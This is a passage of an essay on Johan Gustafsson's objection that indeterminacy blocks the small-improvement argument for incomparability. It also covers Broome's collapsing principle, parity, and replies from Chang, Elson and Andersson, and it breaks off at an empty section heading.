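# Gustafsson on Indeterminacy and the Small-Improvement Argument

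## The small-improvement argument and three ways to read it

The conclusion of the small-improvement argument in value theory and decision theory is that one option can be neither better nor worse than another and still not be equally good. If that is right, a ranking that places every option above, below or level with every other is an incomplete account of both value and what a rational person may prefer. In 2013 the philosopher Johan E. Gustafsson objected that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, that is, neither true nor false.

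### The argument step by step

The standard case is the philosopher Joseph Raz's, from 1986, and it heads the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone can have either of two successful careers, one in law (A) or one as a clarinettist (B). Neither seems the better career. Now make the law career slightly better by raising its pay, say by $1,000, and call the result A+. Is A+ a better career than B? It seems not. A person torn between law and music would probably still be torn. The argument then runs:

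1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So none of the three standard relations, "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", holds between A and B (from 1 and 5).

Suppose that A and B were equally good. Then, by 2 and 4, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts 3, so 5 follows. If two weights balance exactly, adding a gram to either pan tips the scale, but a small raise does not make law the better career. The improvement has to be small because a large enough raise might well make law better, and premise 3 would then be false. It also has to be an improvement in the respect under comparison, which Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the "covering consideration". Here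 that respect is goodness as a career, and it must stay the same from one premise to the next.

Premise 4 follows from the more familiar principle that "at least as good as" is transitive. Suppose A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good. Then A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, which premise 2 rules out. So A+ is better than B.

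Some presentations leave this premise out. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) instead uses the rule that equally good items can replace each other in any comparison, but Thomas Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this rule entails premise 4. Raleigh also shows that the argument can be reversed. If premises 1 to 3 are true and one of the three standard relations must hold, then A and B are equally good and premise 4 fails. So the three judgments about the careers do not by themselves favour giving up one principle over the other, and anyone who uses the argument against complete rankings needs an independent reason to trust transitivity more. Raleigh is right about the logic, but how much it matters depends on how hard one finds it to believe that A+ could be better than A, and A exactly as good as B, without A+ being better than B. Gustafsson's objection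 requires giving up neither principle.

It may also be that one of the careers is better, or that they are exactly equal, and nobody can tell. Donald Regan argued against Raz that a rational person should conclude from such a case only that they are uncertain how the options compare. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is hard to believe. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to insist that some hidden fact settles which drink tastes better to this person. The reply is weaker for careers, where nobody has the same authority over the answer. But one such case is enough to establish that sometimes none of the three relations holds.

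### Values, preferences and completeness

The argument so far concerns which career is better, but an older version concerns what someone prefers, with "preferred to" replacing "better than" and "indifferent" replacing "equally good". In 1954 Leonard Savage used a small bonus as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference, though, as *Hard Choices* notes, he drew no conclusion about incomparability. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa concluded from a case of this kind that the alternatives are incomparable. In the passage that Raleigh quotes, he imagines a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. Raz carried the reasoning over to value, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicts between moral requirements, and Chang gave the argument its name.

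One version may succeed while the other fails. Showing that a person has such preferences does not settle whether they are rational, and decision theorists defend completeness only as a rule for rational preferences.

Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y" (or, in the value version, "at least as good as"). The definitions in Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, are then short:

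- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Strict preference** (X ≻ Y): X ≽ Y, and not Y ≽ X.
- **Indifference** (X ∼ Y): X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.
- **Preferential gap** (X ∥ Y): neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

Completeness is an axiom of expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Completeness allows indifference between two options but rules out a preferential gap.

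On paper the difference between indifference and a gap is sharp. In practice it is surprisingly hard to find. Both relations are symmetrical, and in neither case does the agent prefer one option to the other. Gustafsson observes that if one took an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory and replaced every indifference with a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before. Something else has to tell the two apart, and his answer is a small-improvement test turned upside down. A souring of the law career, written A−, is the same career made slightly worse, for instance by a small pay cut. Someone indifferent between A and B should prefer B to A−. Someone with a gap between them may prefer A to A− and still have no preference between A− and B:

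A ≻ A− ∥ B.

Gustafsson stipulates that a gap remains after at least some souring of at least one of the two options. If every souring would create a preference between the options, his arguments can treat the agent as indifferent.

### Incomparability, parity or indeterminacy

Suppose the clarinet career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary varies. Law is plainly the worse career if the salary is low enough, and plainly the better one if it is high enough. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, used line-ups of this kind to ask what happens in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), if exactly one version of the law career lies in this middle zone, Broome counts it as equally good as the clarinet career. But in the small-improvement case, A and A+ both seem to lie in the zone, and they cannot both be exactly as good as B if A+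 is better than A. Philosophers disagree about what is true inside that wider zone.

Those who believe in incomparability accept the argument as it stands. In their view, anyone who calls A better, B better or the two careers equally good says something false. Raz takes this view of the two careers, and a preferential gap is the counterpart for preferences. Raz uses "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably, but the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "incommensurable" for any pair that fails all three relations and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation of any kind between them.

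The narrower use of "incomparable" leaves open the possibility of parity. Chang agrees that none of the three standard relations holds in such cases, but does not accept that the options are therefore incomparable. That conclusion requires what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the assumption that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. She imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who overlooks a relation by calling any two equally good things incomparable. Chang thinks that believers in the trichotomy may have overlooked one too, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She supports this with a separate argument about chains of small differences. Derek Parfit's "imprecise equality" is a similar idea, and Parfit insisted that it did not come from vague concepts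 or missing knowledge.

So defenders of incomparability and of parity both accept step 6 but disagree about what follows from it. Defenders of the indeterminacy reading do not accept that the argument has established step 6. They think the comparison between law and music may be a borderline case, as some men are borderline cases of baldness.

Baldness is the usual example of vagueness. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but for some men in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Counting their hairs would not help, because the indeterminacy comes from the imprecision of the word "bald" and not from ignorance of the facts. One way to reason about such words is to consider their sharpenings, the admissible ways of making them precise. If we assume for simplicity that only the number of hairs matters, one sharpening of "bald" might put the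 limit at 10,000 hairs and another at 20,000. A statement is true if it is true on all sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.

For a man with 15,000 hairs, "He is bald" is true on the second sharpening and false on the first, so it is indeterminate. "He is bald or he is not bald" is true on both. So "P or Q" can be true even when neither P nor Q is true.

### Complete but indeterminate

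"Better career" plausibly has sharpenings as well, which differ in how much weight they give to the various things that make a career good. A toy model shows what follows. Score each career out of ten for security and for fulfilment. Law gets 8 and 4, the clarinet 4 and 8. Let w be the weight on security and 1 − w the weight on fulfilment. The totals are:

- law: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- clarinet: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

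Law is at least as good when w is ½ or more, and the clarinet is at least as good when w is ½ or less. Suppose that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is an admissible sharpening. Whichever weight one picks, at least one of the careers is at least as good as the other, so the sentence "A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A" is true on every sharpening and therefore true. But its first half is false at 0.4 and its second half is false at 0.6, so neither half is determinately true. With D for "it is determinately true that":

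D(A ≽ B or B ≽ A), but neither D(A ≽ B) nor D(B ≽ A).

In this sense a ranking can be complete yet indeterminate. Preferences can be too, if it is unsettled which complete ranking a person's attitudes amount to. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, starts from the law and clarinet case and notes that it seems reasonable to be reluctant to judge either that law is at least as preferred as music or that music is at least as preferred as law. This reluctance fits both incomplete preferences and complete but indeterminate ones, so we cannot tell from the reluctance alone which kind a person has.

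Some writers use "indeterminate" for a different structure. Raz accepted both incomparability and indeterminacy, and on the 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's account of his view, a comparison is indeterminate when the whole claim "either one is better or they are of equal value" is neither true nor false. In the toy model, that whole claim is true and only its parts are unsettled.

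The same set of complete rankings can represent either a preferential gap or indeterminacy, depending on whether disagreement among the rankings makes a comparison false or indeterminate. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in an example that Gustafsson discusses, models a person with incomplete preferences as undecided between several complete rankings, and counts as the person's preferences only what all of those rankings share. If the rankings are those given by the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, they disagree about whether A is at least as preferred as B, and about whether B is at least as preferred as A. Both statements are therefore false in Rabinowicz's model, and the result is a preferential gap. If the same rankings are instead treated as sharpenings, both statements are indeterminate and completeness still holds.

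The toy model also has completeness built into it, since every weight gives each career a total, and any two totals can be ranked. Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl (cited in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry), argue that ordinary comparative language guarantees completeness, leaving no room for options that fail all three standard relations. A believer in incomparability can reply that some admissible ways of making "better career" precise leave law and music unranked. If even one does so while others rank them, it is indeterminate, rather than true, that one career is at least as good as the other.

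## How indeterminacy blocks the argument

Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are both denials. Premise 1 is that neither career is better than the other, and premise 3 is that the better-paid law career is not better than the clarinet career. Gustafsson objects that it might be indeterminate whether one career is better. If so, it is right not to affirm that it is better, but a mistake to deny it.

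### Two readings of the premises

On the plain reading, "not better" means it is false that one career is better than the other. Premise 2, that A+ is better than A, and premise 4, which follows from transitivity, are then safe. But premises 1 and 3 need not be true. People's reluctance to rank the careers does not establish them, since it is just as consistent with indeterminacy.

A defender of the argument could retreat to what the reluctance does support, and read "not better" as "not determinately better". With D again for "it is determinately true that", and ≻ for "is better than", the premises about the careers become:

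- not D(A ≻ B), and not D(B ≻ A)
- D(A+ ≻ A)
- not D(A+ ≻ B)

These can all be true. It also follows that A and B are not determinately equally good, because if they were, transitivity would make A+ determinately better than B. So none of the three standard relations determinately holds. But it may still be determinate that one of the three holds, just as it is determinate that a borderline bald man is either bald or not bald. The weakened premises are therefore compatible with both completeness and transitivity, and the argument no longer establishes incomparability. Gustafsson credits a related point to Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. Henrik Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, explains that the argument would need "A is better than B" to be determinately false, not merely not determinately true.

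The earlier model of the two careers illustrates this if the scores are more extreme. The numbers here are not Gustafsson's. Law (A) scores 10 for security and 0 for fulfilment, the clarinet (B) scores 0 and 10, and the better-paid law career (A+) scores 10.5 and 0. If w is again the weight on security, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, then A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and A+ is worth 10.5w.

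| w | A | B | A+ | Premise 1: neither A nor B is better | Premise 3: A+ is not better than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.20 | false | true |
| 0.49 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 5.145 | false | false |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.25 | true | false |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 6.30 | false | false |

Every weight ranks all three careers, so every sharpening is complete, and A+ is always better than A. Premise 1 is true at a weight of 0.5 and false at every other weight. Premise 3 is true when 10.5w is at most 10(1 − w), which holds up to a weight of about 0.488, and false at higher weights. Both premises are therefore indeterminate, but they are never true at the same weight, so their conjunction is false on every sharpening. This does not depend on the particular numbers, because if a complete and transitive sharpening makes neither A nor B better, it makes them equally good, and then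 A+ is better than B.

The model also reveals a drawback of the diagnosis. Premise 1 holds at a single weight, so "one of the two careers is better" is true on every sharpening but one. Many people feel fairly sure that neither career is better, but if the model is roughly right, that is false on almost every sharpening. Gustafsson's defender has to reply that these people mistake the lack of a true answer for a negative answer. The mistake is believable, since in both cases the correct response to "Is law better?" is something other than "yes", but Chang's objections from phenomenology and perplexity challenge this reply.

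Nicolas Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, had already objected that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to the vagueness of "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". Gustafsson takes Espinoza to hold that the mere possibility of such indeterminacy defeats the argument, and thinks this objection fails. The two positions are close, but the difference matters, because blocking the argument requires a reason to doubt the particular comparisons it relies on. The possibility of borderline cases of baldness is no reason to doubt that a man with a full head of hair is not bald. Similarly, the fact that comparisons of value can be vague does not make any premise about law and music untrue.

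### Broome's argument against incomparability

None of this rules out incomparability. In 1997, however, Broome argued for the stronger claim that alleged cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness. The main premise is the collapsing principle, which Broome puts forward for every comparative "Fer than", such as "heavier than" or "better than":

Whenever "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is not false, "x is Fer than y" is true.

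Luke Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, sets out Broome's argument with a philosophy job and a range of banking jobs. Banking is clearly worse than philosophy at $10,000 a year and clearly better at $1m. Suppose that for some stretch of salaries in between, the jobs are incomparable. The top of this stretch is presumably blurred, since it is hard to believe that one more dollar turns a banking job from incomparable with philosophy into better than it. So pick a banking job from the blurred region, where it is indeterminate whether the job is incomparable with the philosophy job or better. Then:

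1. It is false that the philosophy job is better, because the banking job is either incomparable with it or better than it.
2. It is not false that the banking job is better, because that is indeterminate.
3. So, by the collapsing principle, it is true that the banking job is better.

But the banking job came from the region where this was supposed to be indeterminate. The same reasoning applies to every job in that region, so the region cannot exist and the stretch of incomparable jobs must have a sharp edge. Broome finds a sharp edge implausible and concludes that there is no such stretch, only a zone between the clearly worse and the clearly better salaries where it is indeterminate which job is better. The collapsing principle does not apply in that zone, because it is not false that the philosophy job is better and not false that the banking job is.

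Andersson points out that the argument works equally well against parity, since a zone of parity would presumably have vague boundaries too. But Rabinowicz noticed that the argument excludes only determinate incomparability. If it is only ever indeterminate whether two jobs are incomparable, the collapsing principle does not apply to them.

Broome defends the principle by arguing that the slightest asymmetry is enough for one thing to be Fer than another, as the slightest tilt of the scales is enough for one object to be heavier. Andersson adapts another of Broome's arguments, about a prize for the best philosopher. Suppose it is false that Cleo is a better philosopher than David, but not false that David is better than Cleo. Tossing a coin seems wrong, so the prize should go to David. Since it should go to the better philosopher, David must be the better one.

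Gustafsson is not convinced by Broome's defence of the principle, and the prize example is indeed weak evidence for it. David is the safe choice because Cleo is certainly not better. That explains why one should not toss a coin, and it does not require David to be better. Andersson adds that perhaps nobody should get the prize.

Sharpenings don't support the collapsing principle either. Suppose x is better than y on some sharpenings and exactly as good on the others. Then it is false that y is better and not false that x is better, but it is not true that x is better. The principle rules out this combination, yet it occurs in the weighted careers example. If we raise the law career's security score to 15, law is exactly as good as the clarinet at a weight of 0.4 (both are worth 6) and better at every higher weight. A defender of the principle could remove this case by making 0.4 an inadmissible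 weight, but other cases are harder to remove.

### Alarm clocks and cavaliers

Andrés Garcia and Jakob Werkmäster (2024) observe that objections to the principle have often used borderline cases where it is unclear whether some property matters to a comparison or whether the things compared have it.

Erik Carlson gives an example of indeterminacy about which features matter. Two alarm clocks are identical except that one is waterproof. It may be indeterminate whether the waterproof one is a better alarm clock, because it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof is a merit in something unlikely to get wet. Being waterproof is certainly not a defect, so it is false that the ordinary clock is better. The collapsing principle then implies that the waterproof clock is definitely better, which seems wrong.

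Broome answers that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value. The collapsing principle excludes such indeterminacy, and the example assumes it without showing that it exists. Andersson thinks this reply leaves the two sides deadlocked, since those who find the principle intuitive will reject the example and everyone else will reject the principle. But Broome's side must also explain why, if it can be indeterminate whether security deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, it cannot be indeterminate whether being waterproof deserves a small weight or none. Cristian Constantinescu proposed instead to restrict the principle to comparisons without such properties. Andersson objects that this restriction would need its own argument, and that the restricted principle could not exclude incomparability in the comparisons it left out.

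Gustafsson's own counterexample avoids Broome's answer. In the version in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), A and B are prospective cavaliers who are alike in every relevant respect, except that A is clearly not bald and it is indeterminate whether B is. Baldness definitely makes someone a worse cavalier, if only for superficial reasons, so B is surely not better than A. But it is indeterminate whether B has the one flaw that could set them apart, so it should be indeterminate whether A is better. The collapsing principle instead implies that A is definitely better. It is clear in this case which features matter, and the only indeterminacy is whether B has one of them.

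Carlson suggested that the principle's defenders could resist this by adopting a "monadic" version of it, about simple predicates, on which "x is Fer than y" is true whenever "y is F" is false and "x is F" is not false. It is false that A is bald and not false that B is, so B is balder than A. The cavaliers then differ in a relevant respect after all, and A is better.

The first of several problems with this reply is that Carlson's own variation on the cavaliers undermines the monadic version. Suppose that B is definitely bald, that A is borderline bald, and that, given their other qualities, each is a good cavalier if and only if he is not bald. Then it is false that B is a good cavalier, and it is indeterminate whether A is. The monadic version therefore implies that A is definitely better than B. But only not being bald could make A better, and it is indeterminate whether A is bald. Gustafsson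 concludes that using the monadic version to rescue the original principle assumes the point at issue.

Baldness also depends on how evenly the hair is spread. Gustafsson imagines that A has less hair than B, but A's hair is evenly spread, so A is clearly not bald, while B has thin patches that make B a borderline case. If it is indeterminate how to weigh the amount of hair against its spread, it is indeterminate which of them is balder. The monadic version looks right for "tall", where only height matters, but goodness usually has many dimensions.

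Even if B is balder, it does not follow that B is a worse cavalier. Perhaps only being bald counts against a cavalier, not how close he is to being bald. Andersson, who defends the monadic reply, must also assume that if being F counts against something, then the F-er of two otherwise identical things is always worse. Rabinowicz offered Andersson a counterexample. A pitcher with a hole in its bottom is useless, and a second hole does not make it worse. Andersson answers that holes count against a pitcher only while it is still usable, but admits that replies of this sort may not be very convincing.

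### Elson's charge of contradiction

Elson objects, more seriously, that anyone who accepts both borderline cases and the collapsing principle is led into contradiction. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B ten tall men and one borderline tall man, and set C eleven tall men. It is false that A is settaller than B, and not false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, so the borderline man must be tall. By the same reasoning, C is settaller than B, so the borderline man must not be tall. Elson concludes that if borderline cases make sense, the principle is false. If they do not, the principle has nothing to apply to, and Broome can no longer explain incomparability as vagueness.

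Although Gustafsson himself rejects the principle, he thinks Elson is wrong about the contradiction. This matters because Broome's argument takes vagueness as a premise. If the principle by itself ruled out borderline cases, the argument could not succeed.

He answers the first example with a point about grammar. Broome's principle applies to comparatives that come from a predicate, as "taller than" comes from "tall". There is no predicate "settall", and in "contains more tall men" the word "more" means "a greater number of". The distinction affects which logical principles hold. "Taller than" is plausibly transitive, while "a little bit taller than" is not.

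Elson's reasoning has a better chance with a genuine comparative, such as "more populous than". Suppose one country has ten million inhabitants, a second has ten million plus one borderline inhabitant, who lives on the border, and a third has ten million and one. The principle implies that the second country is more populous than the first and less populous than the third. This yields a contradiction only if being more populous requires having at least one more inhabitant. Gustafsson observes that one can consistently deny this and hold that populousness comes in finer degrees than whole people.

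Elson gives another example with a genuine comparative. A traveller prefers large countries to small ones, but does not care about size within either group. China, France and Ireland are equally good destinations apart from their size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is better than Ireland, so France must be large. It also implies that China is better than France, so France must not be large. Gustafsson replies that these inferences assume that one country can be better than another here only if it is large and the other is not. One could say instead that France is better than Ireland if France is borderline large and Ireland is not large at all.

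This removes the contradiction but leaves the principle considerably implausible. If France is better than Ireland on every sharpening, it is better even on a sharpening of "large" that excludes both countries, where the traveller has no reason to prefer France. So the defender must either reject Elson's description of the traveller or deny that "better destination" is sharpened together with "large". Gustafsson seems right that the principle is implausible but not contradictory.

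### A weaker principle

Andersson finds the principle attractive and defended it in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), but concluded that without a better argument for it, the debate seemed headed for a stalemate. In the 2017 thesis, Andersson likewise concludes that we cannot rely on the principle to rule out incomparability or parity. The thesis also includes Anders Herlitz's suggestion to keep the principle's conditions but weaken its conclusion from "x is Fer than y" to "x is Fer than y or equally as F". Andersson and Herlitz later argued for a weaker principle in *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle* (2018).

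Herlitz's suggested change is small, but it deals with the counterexamples. The waterproof clock is better than the ordinary one on some sharpenings and equally good on the others, so it is at least as good on all of them, and the weaker principle requires only that. The same is true of the cavaliers. The contradiction about the eleventh man also disappears, since set B no longer has to contain more tall men than set A.

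Broome could still use the weaker principle. At the zone's blurred upper boundary, a banking job is better than the philosophy job on some sharpenings and incomparable with it on others. On the sharpenings where the two are incomparable, the banking job is not at least as good as the philosophy job, so the weaker principle rules out this mixture too.

But a believer in incomparability thinks that this mixture is exactly what one finds at the edge of the zone. Broome's comparison with a pair of scales doesn't help, because any two weights are already comparable. The weaker principle therefore still needs a defence that does not assume comparability. One can also hold the vagueness view without any such principle. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, instead tries to shift the burden of proof onto the view's opponents.

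Unless someone supplies that defence, law and the clarinet may be incomparable over some range of salaries, with no exact salary at which the range begins or ends. Gustafsson's objection allows for this, but he denies that the small raise proves it, because a small raise can just as easily fail to settle an indeterminate comparison.

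## Replies from defenders of incomparability and parity

Ruth Chang, the main defender of parity, accepts much of what Gustafsson needs. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), she grants Klocksiem's point that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. So anyone who concludes that law and music are incomparable, or on a par, needs a further reason to think that the comparison is not a borderline case. Chang had offered two such reasons in 2002, an argument from phenomenology and an argument from perplexity, and Gustafsson rejected both in 2013. Her later work develops these objections to the vagueness view without replying to him, although the 2022 chapter answers several of the view's other defenders.

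### How a hard comparison feels

The argument from phenomenology is that judging a hard case does not feel like judging a borderline one. We find it unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. But Chang thinks that when the choice between two careers is hard, it seems to us that neither is better, rather than unclear whether one is.

Gustafsson's diagnosis implies that this impression is mistaken, but is there any reason to think so independent of the diagnosis? Ryan Wasserman objected in 2004 that Chang's contrast is unfair, because "bald" applies to one thing and "better" compares two. Elson finds this objection decisive, while Chang sees no relevant difference in how the cases feel.

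A fairer test would use a comparative that everyone agrees is vague. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) compares Gandhi and Churchill in the late 1920s. Gandhi's hair was short, thinning and fairly evenly spread, while Churchill's was longer and thicker but left empty patches. Which of them was balder? "Neither" seems about as natural an answer as it does for the careers, and few people would take it as evidence of a fourth relation between degrees of baldness. Chang might, since she leaves open that a bicycle and a piece of lumber could be on a par in bulkiness. But if parity extends to ordinary comparisons like these, we can no longer use the feeling that neither option is ahead to distinguish hard choices from the cases that vagueness usually explains.

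### Settling the question by stipulation

The argument from perplexity is harder to answer. In a thought experiment that Elson quotes, Chang imagines Jack playing a game where he has to sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. Jack knows all the relevant facts, and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if another player, Jill, puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. Now suppose Jack has to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Chang thinks that tossing a coin would not be proper here, and that if Jill decided differently, she and Jack would have something to argue about.

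In *Hard Choices*, Chang relies on this contrast to set indeterminacy aside. She writes that semantic indeterminacy is the wrong kind of thing to explain hard choices, because such choices are not plausibly a matter of what words mean. She also argues that if indeterminacy of any kind were the explanation, the choices would not be hard, because it would always be rational to resolve the matter arbitrarily.

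The 2022 chapter uses the term "resolutional remainder" for what an arbitrary stipulation leaves unresolved. If someone comparing investment banking with interior design stipulates that banking is the better career, the question of how the two compare is still open. Chang insists that this does not depend on unease or high stakes. A teacher who stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled how the paintings compare, even though very little depends on it. She also thinks it does not help to locate the vagueness in the world instead of in language. On that account, the world could be any of several fully precise ways and it is indeterminate which of them is actual, but one could still pick one arbitrarily.

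Critics have attacked both halves of the contrast. Elson denies that hard comparisons leave anything substantive to argue about. If Jack and Jill are fully informed and agree that the case is a hard one, they agree that it is not true that Mozart was more creative, that Michelangelo was, or that the two artists were equally creative. Elson asks why Jack, if he has grounds for choosing Mozart that concern only creativity, doesn't think that Mozart was more creative.

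Elson also thinks that baldness and creativity differ in too many other ways to make a good test, and suggests a more closely matched pair of cases. Two admissions officers have one place left and two applicants. One applicant has test scores about 5% better, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the officers are told to admit the best candidates, which makes the choice hard. In the other, they are told to admit the applicant with the higher scores unless that person has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, which is a vague instruction. Elson's intuition is that the officers choose arbitrarily in both versions. Chang could reply that the officers in the first version may have to choose arbitrarily without having settled which applicant is better.

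Zeller, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, disputes the other half, the claim that stipulation settles borderline cases. According to Zeller, vagueness involves competing similarities, so there is always some reason to call a borderline bald man bald and some reason to call him not bald. If so, a coin toss does not settle whether he is bald either, and the contrast disappears.

Chang's description of the game goes some way towards this. She says that flipping the coin does not answer the question "Is Herbert bald?", because the answer is that it is indeterminate. The flip only determines which pile he goes in. But we could also choose a career by flipping a coin, and that wouldn't make the career better. The real disagreement seems to be about whether deciding how much security should count against fulfilment is anything like deciding where to draw the line for baldness. Chang thinks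 it isn't. In reply to Elson, she says that rival conceptions of justice are substantive positions and not just sharpenings of a vague word. This is plausible, and it counts against treating hard choices as purely verbal, but it doesn't establish parity. If one way of weighing security against fulfilment is correct, one career is better or they are equally good, and we don't know which. If no single way is correct, the comparison may still be indeterminate, with the indeterminacy lying in the values and not in the words.

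### What vagueness explains without parity

Elson also argues directly for the vagueness view, in a paper that does not discuss Gustafsson. He aims to show that evaluative vagueness exists anyway and already accounts for the main features of hard comparisons. Suppose whether someone who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy depends only on whether they are rich. A king who gives that much is stingy and a pauper is not. A merchant who is borderline rich must then be borderline stingy, since otherwise it would be unsettled whether stinginess depends on wealth in this way. So vagueness in descriptive words carries over to evaluative ones.

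Most evaluative words also depend on several dimensions, and the exchange rate between them is rarely precise. Elson compares an expensive trip to see polar bears in Manitoba with a cheap beach holiday in Florida. If it is vague how much adventure is worth in money, it can be vague which holiday is better. This vagueness explains why hard comparisons typically arise when each option is better in some respects, and why not all such comparisons are hard. If Manitoba cost only a few kronor more and were far superior otherwise, it would be better at every reasonable exchange rate. The vagueness also explains why exact equality is rare, since the two holidays would have to be equally good at every one of those rates.

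Elson concludes that anyone who accepts incomparability or parity in addition to vagueness must explain why the extra relation is needed. This puts the burden of proof on them but, as Elson acknowledges, does not show that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist. Gustafsson only has to show that the comparison between law and music could well be indeterminate, which is less than Elson wants to establish.

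Chang points out that a word can be vague while its comparative is not, as with "long" and "longer than". Constantinescu agrees about "tall" and "taller than", but argues that other comparatives are vague in their own right. Suppose that intelligence consists only of numerical and verbal ability. One person scores 97 on the numerical test and 52 on the verbal test, and another scores 75 on both. We could remove the vagueness from "intelligent" by stipulating that it means scoring at least 51 on each test. Both people would then be intelligent, but it would be just as unclear which of them is more intelligent. Adding the scores would put the second person ahead by 150 to 149, but that requires a further stipulation about how the abilities combine. Comparisons of careers are more like comparisons of intelligence than comparisons of length.

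Constantinescu lists Gustafsson's 2013 paper among the objections to Broome's vagueness account. That is fair with respect to the collapsing principle, but it can hide the fact that Gustafsson and Broome both think comparisons of this kind can be indeterminate.

In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome no longer relies on the collapsing principle. Elson's traveller example has persuaded him that the principle is not true in every case. He adds in a note that Gustafsson, who rejected this counterexample, missed the argument from sharpenings that supports it. Broome now distinguishes "soft" incommensurateness, which is vagueness, from "hard" incommensurateness, where it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

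Hard comparisons seem to come in degrees, which favours the soft kind. As the lawyer's salary rises through the middle zone, law seems to get closer to being the better career. Vagueness can account for this, because each raise makes law better than the clarinet on more of the sharpenings. In a zone of hard incommensurateness, every version of the law career is simply not better than the clarinet, so the degrees would need another explanation. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Chang objects that careers cannot always be lined up in this way, since a small change may bring in a new consideration or make the career as a whole worse. This objection limits what Broome can say about hard cases in general, but it is difficult to see how it applies to a plain rise in salary.

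### Changing course at a cost

Broome's main argument concerns a series of choices. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother, who needs him, or leave to join the Free French in Britain. On the first day he could travel by a reasonably safe route, but he chooses to stay. By the next day that route has closed, and he chooses to leave by a more dangerous one. Each choice seems acceptable on its own, yet he has ended up with something definitely worse than an option he turned down.

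If the incommensurateness is hard, each of the two choices is definitely permissible, and Broome finds no satisfactory account of where the student went wrong. Perhaps he should have stuck to his intention to stay, but people are allowed to reconsider their intentions. If the incommensurateness is vagueness, then on every sharpening one of the choices was wrong, because either leaving by the safe route is better than staying, or staying is better than leaving by the dangerous route. There may be no fact about which choice was wrong.

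Chang agrees that vagueness has this consequence and counts it against the view. She calls the loss "normative leakage" and thinks that rational people are free to incur it. To explain why, she imagines a world in which we can always see which of two options is better, or that they are equally good. Reasons would then determine everything we do, except when the options were equally good and we should flip a coin. Hard choices leave room for people to determine the direction of their own lives. Someone may choose interior design over a banking job with a bonus, later leave design for a banking job without one, and make no mistake. If the options are on a par, Chang says, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason in its favour, or can "drift" into one without committing to it.

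The student might come to regret having stayed, and Broome thinks it could then be perfectly reasonable for him to leave by the dangerous route, because the fault would lie mostly in his first choice. But Chang is right that, on Broome's view, the student must have made a mistake somewhere. Her objection also applies to Gustafsson's reading if every sharpening ranks the options completely and one ought always to choose the better of two.

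Many people do seem to change careers at some cost without ever having chosen irrationally. Yet in a 2005 passage that Elson quotes, Chang held that someone who has chosen B over A+ is rationally prohibited from then choosing A over B. If a leading defender of parity has thought that such sequences are forbidden, it can hardly be obvious that they are allowed. Elson thinks that nobody has a convincing theory of these cases, and that seems right.

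### Vagueness as ignorance

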